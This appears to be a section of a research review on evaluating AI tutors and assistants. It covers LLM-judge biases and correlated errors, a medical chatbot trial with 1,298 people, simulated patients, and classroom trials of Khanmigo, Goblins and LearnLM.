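The panel of nine model judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Models from different developers shared nearly as many errors as models from the same developer, so a mixed panel protects against shared errors less than it seems to. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a similar finding from a study of more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors.

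Weighting the more accurate judges or estimating each judge's error rate closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike, and n fell to 1.94. All of these tasks have a fixed set of answers, so judges' errors could overlap less or more when they score tutoring. A panel can still help an evaluator who doesn't know which judge is best, because it protects against choosing a bad one.

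### What the remedies achieved

Soumik tested several remedies on 400 ordinary pairs of answers from MT-Bench and on about 200 pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human or reference verdict, with ordinary pairs first.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders, tie if they conflict | Reasoning first | Both orders, reasoning and rubric |
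|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% / 74% | 59% / 70% | 65% / 87% | 70% / 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% / 80% | 68% / 79% | 66% / 83% | 71% / 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% / 84% | 67% / 76% | 66% / 84% | 66% / 77% |
| GPT-4o | 65% / 73% | 67% / 62% | 65% / 76% | 66% / 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% / 67% | 68% / 60% | 66% / 71% | 70% / 54% |

Showing the judge both orders helped a little on ordinary pairs but hurt when one answer was clearly better. If the judge picks the right answer in one order and the wrong one in the other, the result is a tie, which counts as a mistake. Choosing between A's polished solution and B's useful question may be more like judging a pair with a clearly better answer, so an automatic tie would be a poor rule for tutoring. When *SimulatorArena* asked a judge to pick out the real user, it resolved such conflicts by using the verdict in which the judge was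 more confident.

Asking judges to reason first was the safest remedy, since it never noticeably lowered agreement. It also reduced Claude's preference for formatting from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. No remedy reduced length bias in all the judges. Removing formatting from the replies before the judge sees them would address formatting bias more directly, and Soumik recommends it for comparing models. For rubrics, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* proposes repeating the judgement with the score options reordered, so that each score appears equally often in each position.

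Norman and colleagues recommend that evaluators check a judge before using it by reporting κ alongside percentage agreement, swapping the order of replies, repeating the scoring at least three times, and testing the judge on both preferences and correct answers. Evaluators should check a highly consistent judge for order bias before calling it reliable.

These checks use short exchanges, so anyone evaluating a tutor also needs people to score some complete conversations. They should report the results separately for each criterion and each kind of student. Meng and Lin's overall correlation of 0.82, reported alone, would have hidden the weaker agreement on relevance and the judge's overly high scores for tutors with disengaged students.

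## What happens with real learners and advice-seekers

A student may fail an exam even if the student and a judge agree that the tutoring conversation went well. So scores from scripted scenarios may not predict what people later know or do, and few researchers have directly tested whether they do. The most direct test comes from medicine.

### Ten cases, three chatbots and 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked people in the UK to decide what to do about a medical problem described in writing. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe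 headache at the cinema.

Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave each model the full scenario and asked it the same two questions.

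| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks it at the end | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

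The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so its rate was at most 48%. The two groups chose the right course of action about equally often.

Information got lost at two points. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only 69% of conversations with participants. Participants then named one about half as often as the models had in those conversations.

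Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models also gave people too many options, suggesting an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

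The course-of-action scores matter most for anyone choosing between chatbots. In the single-turn test, where the models answered alone, GPT-4o led Llama 3 by 16 points. The published test statistics imply that every group of chatbot users scored within two points of the control group, so GPT-4o's lead with real users was about three points at most.

Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the result still reflects both the model's quality and how people used it. The participants weren't ill, and they earned £2.25 each. Someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or might panic and describe it less well. The models date from 2024, and a newer one that asks more questions could draw out some of the symptoms that participants left out.

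### Simulated patients did better than people

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each participant. The simulated patient received the scenario and the two questions, consulted one of the three chatbots, and answered. In 300 conversations, simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants.

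The researchers also checked whether simulated patients had trouble with the same scenarios as people. For each chatbot they fitted a line,

y = a + bx,

where x is the share of simulated patients who got a scenario right and y is the share of real participants who did. If the simulation predicted people's results perfectly, b would be 1. For the course of action, b was 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. A scenario that every simulated patient got right would therefore have a success rate among GPT-4o's real users only 33 points higher than one that every simulated patient got wrong. For naming conditions, b was −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation gave no information about which scenarios people would find hard.

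Each line is based on only ten scenarios, so the slopes are imprecise. Random error in the simulated patients' scores (x) would also flatten the slopes, but it probably isn't the main reason the slope for course of action is shallow. In 26 of 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, the ten simulated patients were either all correct or all wrong, while real people varied much more.

The slopes measure how well the simulation predicts which scenarios are hard, not how well it predicts which chatbot is best. Three chatbots would be too few to test the latter, since two unrelated rankings of three are identical one time in six. The result also applies only to one fairly simple way of prompting a simulated patient. A profile of how a particular person writes, like those in *SimulatorArena*, might have helped.

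Exam scores were no better at predicting how users would do. The researchers selected 236 medical licensing benchmark questions that covered the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

### Ten thousand attempts at a program

In a programming course, the student's next attempt gives some evidence of what the student did with the tutor's advice. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,235 submissions from an introductory course at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a student's program failed a test, GPT-4 commented on the program. In autumn 2024, GPT-4 was told only to act as a tutor. In autumn 2025, it was told to first pick likely misconceptions from a list written by the instructors, then address them in its comment.

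GPT-4.1, acting as judge, rated each comment on the eight criteria that Maurya and colleagues defined for tutors. It then compared the student's program before and after to determine whether the student had used each sentence of the comment and, if so, whether they had applied it correctly.

| Measure | General tutor, 2024 | Misconception tutor, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating: locates the mistake | 90.0% | 95.8% |
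| Rating: doesn't reveal the answer | 94.0% | 99.7% |
| Rating: makes the next step clear | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| Sentences used, lowest to highest of five assignments | 64–74% | 81–86% |
| Used sentences applied correctly, assignment 1 | 26.3% | 56.0% |
| Used sentences applied correctly, assignment 4 | 60.2% | 55.6% |

Both tutors' ratings were close to the maximum and never differed by more than six percentage points. The share of sentences that students used differed between the tutors by 9 to 21 percentage points, depending on the assignment.

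Ratings and student behaviour diverged most clearly as the course got harder. The misconception tutor's advantage in identifying and locating mistakes grew on later assignments. But its lead in how often students applied the advice correctly shrank from 30 points on the first assignment to three on the third, and the older tutor was ahead on the fourth. A tutor can score well on a rubric for an accurate diagnosis that the student doesn't know how to act on.

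Students' behaviour can also be misleading. When the misconception tutor gave away the answer, students correctly applied 79% of the comments they used, compared with 53% when it didn't. The pattern was the same for the older tutor's comments, and Niousha and colleagues suspect that the students were copying.

Both tutors used the same model, so a stronger model doesn't explain the difference. The students may explain part of it, because each tutor taught a different year group and the 2025 students may have been more used to working with AI. Students also saw which tests their program had failed, so they may have made some of the "used" changes without the tutor's help. A shorter comment can also score higher because it has fewer sentences to ignore. The researchers want to repeat the comparison with students randomly assigned within one semester, and to test them later, because neither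 measure shows what a student learned.

They also conclude that whether students found a comment helpful is more strongly associated with behaviour than with ratings. Both behaviour measures were statistically significant, and most of the rubric's points weren't. But the pseudo-R², which measures how much a model improves on a guess made without any of the measures, was 0.0047 for behaviour and 0.0048 for the ratings. Neither is much help in predicting what a given student found helpful.

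### Two Cambridge studies with human teachers

Human teachers outperformed AI maths tutors in two Cambridge studies reported at the start of December 2026. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that AI teaching was fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. According to Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026), one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. A test that checked only whether each reply was mathematically correct would miss this weakness.

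*How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (Ennion, 2025) describes the design of the other study, a randomised trial at a sixth-form college. About 150 students worked through up to eight maths questions that were meant to be too hard for them. They had help from a teacher, a simplified version of Khan Academy's AI tutor Khanmigo, or the internet, and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

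*研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Xinhua story on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reports on a study comparing AI tutoring with a teacher's. Students worked in two 20-minute rounds, and both the teacher and the AI gave hints without giving answers. Students with the teacher solved the most questions, and their perceived difficulty of the task fell the most between rounds. Students with the AI reported more effort in the second round than those with the teacher. A rubric that rewards making students work could therefore favour the AI, although its students solved fewer questions.

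Afterwards, 19.2% of the AI group felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of the teacher group and 32% of the search engine group. These percentages match 10 of 52, 3 of 52 and 16 of 50 students, and the group sizes add up to the 154 questionnaires in the analysis. With groups this small, the difference between the AI and teacher groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07 in an exact test). The evidence that the teacher group was less stressed than the search engine group is much stronger.

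Because students were assigned at random, the more motivated ones were unlikely to end up mainly in one group. But students may try harder, or worry less, when a person is paying attention to them, so the teacher and the AI may have differed in more than their teaching. The trial also counted questions that students solved with help available, so it can't show what they could do alone.

In randomised trials with 1,222 participants, Liu, Christian and colleagues (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026) found that AI help improved people's immediate results, but that they gave up sooner and did worse on their own once the AI was gone. A final score taken while the assistant was still answering questions would have favoured the AI.

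### Help that students can ignore

In a scripted test, the student always writes back, but pupils in a classroom can close the chat window or never open it. *One Click Away* (2026) describes a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils in remedial maths sessions used Khan Academy's exercises with Khanmigo, which the researchers had set to coach pupils without giving answers. Over a school year, this raised their maths scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations.

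Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that access to Khanmigo didn't improve results beyond what Khan Academy practice achieves alone, so the gain seems to come from practice. Without a comparison with plain practice, the trial would have looked like evidence for the AI tutor. Many tutoring rubrics reward the kind of questions Khanmigo asks, but these questions don't help pupils who don't answer them.

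*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies that seem to reach opposite conclusions, both led by Jing Liu at the University of Maryland and released together in October 2026. In Deer Valley, Arizona, 6,000 middle school pupils had access to Goblins, an AI tutor that helps with problems by text, voice and a virtual whiteboard. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The organisation that commissioned the study equates this to about three months of learning.

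Pupils were not randomly assigned to use Goblins, so keener pupils, who would have scored higher anyway, may have used it more. The bias could also run the other way, because the programme encouraged teachers to give Goblins to struggling pupils. The usage figures are more informative. Half the pupils reached two problems a week, which is unusually high for educational software, but only 6% used Goblins for at least half an hour a week. Liu thinks pupils liked talking to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Teachers also chose the problems, so some of the use reflects what they assigned.

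For the second study, Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the university's own AI assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. The other 15 taught the same courses without it. Students in the courses with the assistant were less engaged and got lower grades. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the Goblins result, but 30 professors is a small number. If each had taught 40 students and a tenth of the variation in grades lay between professors, the 1,200 students would be worth only

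1,200 / (1 + 39 × 0.1) = 245

independent students. The trial also measures what happens when a course offers an assistant, whether or not each student uses it. The assistant could explain everything well and still lower grades if students stopped doing the reading.

The studies differ in the tool, the age of the students, the teachers' role and the strength of the design, so they don't contradict each other. SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a brief from Stanford University, concludes that the effect of AI tutoring software depends as much on how teachers or parents integrate it as on its quality. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), reports another randomised trial, which varied the design of the practice for more than 6,000 middle school pupils. In an account by Fasiang and Barshay, Oreopoulos credits AI with "a little bit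 of benefit" and stresses that the team tried only four combinations of features.

### LearnLM with pupils in five schools

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports on the LearnLM Team's trial with the maths platform Eedi, which involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools over seven weeks in May and June 2025. Pupils didn't have to ask for help, because it appeared whenever they got the first question on a topic wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive written hints and 74 to receive tutoring by chat. The platform then randomly assigned each tutoring session to a human tutor or LearnLM, and a human tutor checked every message before it went out.

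| What the pupil got right | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Any question on the topic after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| The first question on the next topic, before any new help | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25% |

The gaps between groups depend on which final score is used. On the second try, LearnLM's pupils were 28 points ahead of those with hints, but on the next topic they were only ten points ahead. The two kinds of tutoring were almost level on the second try but 5.5 points apart on the next topic.

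That last difference is uncertain. Its 95% credible interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, and the researchers estimate a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. LearnLM's advantage over written hints is practically certain. The next topic came soon after the tutoring, so the result doesn't show what pupils remembered weeks later.

The trial tested LearnLM with an experienced teacher in control. The tutors sent 74.4% of its 3,617 drafts unchanged, and a later review found only five factual errors. But 44.3% of their edits changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood or lost patience. One tutor described the typical pupil's reaction as "Can I go now?" Without supervision, some of these pupils might have stopped answering, as many apparently did with Khanmigo. The platform also gave LearnLM the misconception behind the pupil's wrong answer.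 In Hanna's case, LearnLM would have started with the information about the brackets, whereas assistant B has to find it out.

Supervising LearnLM may also have improved the human tutors. Several said they had learned new ways of asking questions from its drafts, and the same people taught the sessions without it. Any such improvement would have made the measured difference between the two kinds of tutoring too small.

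LearnLM is one of the few tutors with both scripted results and a trial with real pupils. In the Eedi trial in schools, it did at least as well as human teachers when supervised. Role-play results for an earlier version were consistent with this, as reviewers preferred it to three rival models. But the simulated student used by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues gained far less from LearnLM 2.0 Flash than from DeepSeek V3. The version in the Eedi trial was also built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it may have been nearly the same tutor. A developer who relied on the simulated gains might therefore have dropped a tutor that worked well in schools. The comparison isn't exact, because the Eedi trial used different problems and a different prompt. It also didn't include DeepSeek V3, which might have done better still.

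### Why so few assistants have both kinds of score

Testing whether scripted scores predict results with people requires at least two assistants that have both. Bean and colleagues have both for three assistants. *SimulatorArena* has both for nine, but its main comparison uses people's ratings of the conversation, which may differ from what they learned. *StudentBench* has both expert ratings and learning gains, but the experts weren't rating conversations. The Tennessee, Maryland and first Eedi trials and Ennion's study each tested one AI assistant against a teacher, hints, a search engine or ordinary practice. Scripted tests mostly compare AI assistants with each other, so their results often can't be matched with results from studies with people, even when both are accurate.

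The registration of a second Eedi trial, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, similarly notes that most published evaluations of AI tutors rely on user satisfaction or short laboratory tasks. In the SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, Susanna Loeb, who directs a Stanford centre for tutoring research, says there is no solid evidence that AI tutoring can work at scale in the US.

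Cost is a large part of the explanation. With the error rates used for METIS, a trial that randomly assigns individual pupils to two tutors needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

pupils per tutor, where d is the true difference in standard deviations.

| True difference between the tutors | Pupils per tutor |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 |

In Tennessee, a year of Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised test scores by less than 0.1 standard deviations. Two good AI tutors probably differ by even less, so a trial might need more than 10,000 pupils to show which is better. Adjusting for earlier test scores would reduce that number, and assigning whole classes or schools to a tutor, instead of individual pupils, would raise it.

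The second Eedi trial is larger than the first. According to Eedi's *Launched*, it runs for 12 weeks with 1,525 pupils from ten schools in four arms, and it measures learning with an outside company's test. With about 380 pupils per arm, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 between two arms, on the same assumptions. It could show whether a tutor works much better than the alternative, but it would probably miss the difference between two similar tutors.

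Organizations with many users can detect much smaller effects if they accept a more immediate outcome. Khan Academy tests changes to its tutor on real students and checks whether they get the next exercise right. Giving the tutor a summary of the student's recent work improved next-exercise correctness by 3.4% across 608,000 tutoring conversations. Pointing out missing earlier skills and offering a short review improved it by 2.7% across 1.36 million. This outcome measures the student's own performance, so no judge has to guess whether the tutor's reply was helpful, but it doesn't prove that the student will remember the method in a month.

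Such a company could also run every version of its tutor through a set of scripted conversations before release. After ten versions, it could compare their ranking by scripted scores with their ranking by real students' results. A rank correlation of about 0.65 or more would be statistically significant, and would be direct evidence that the scripted scores predict something about real students.
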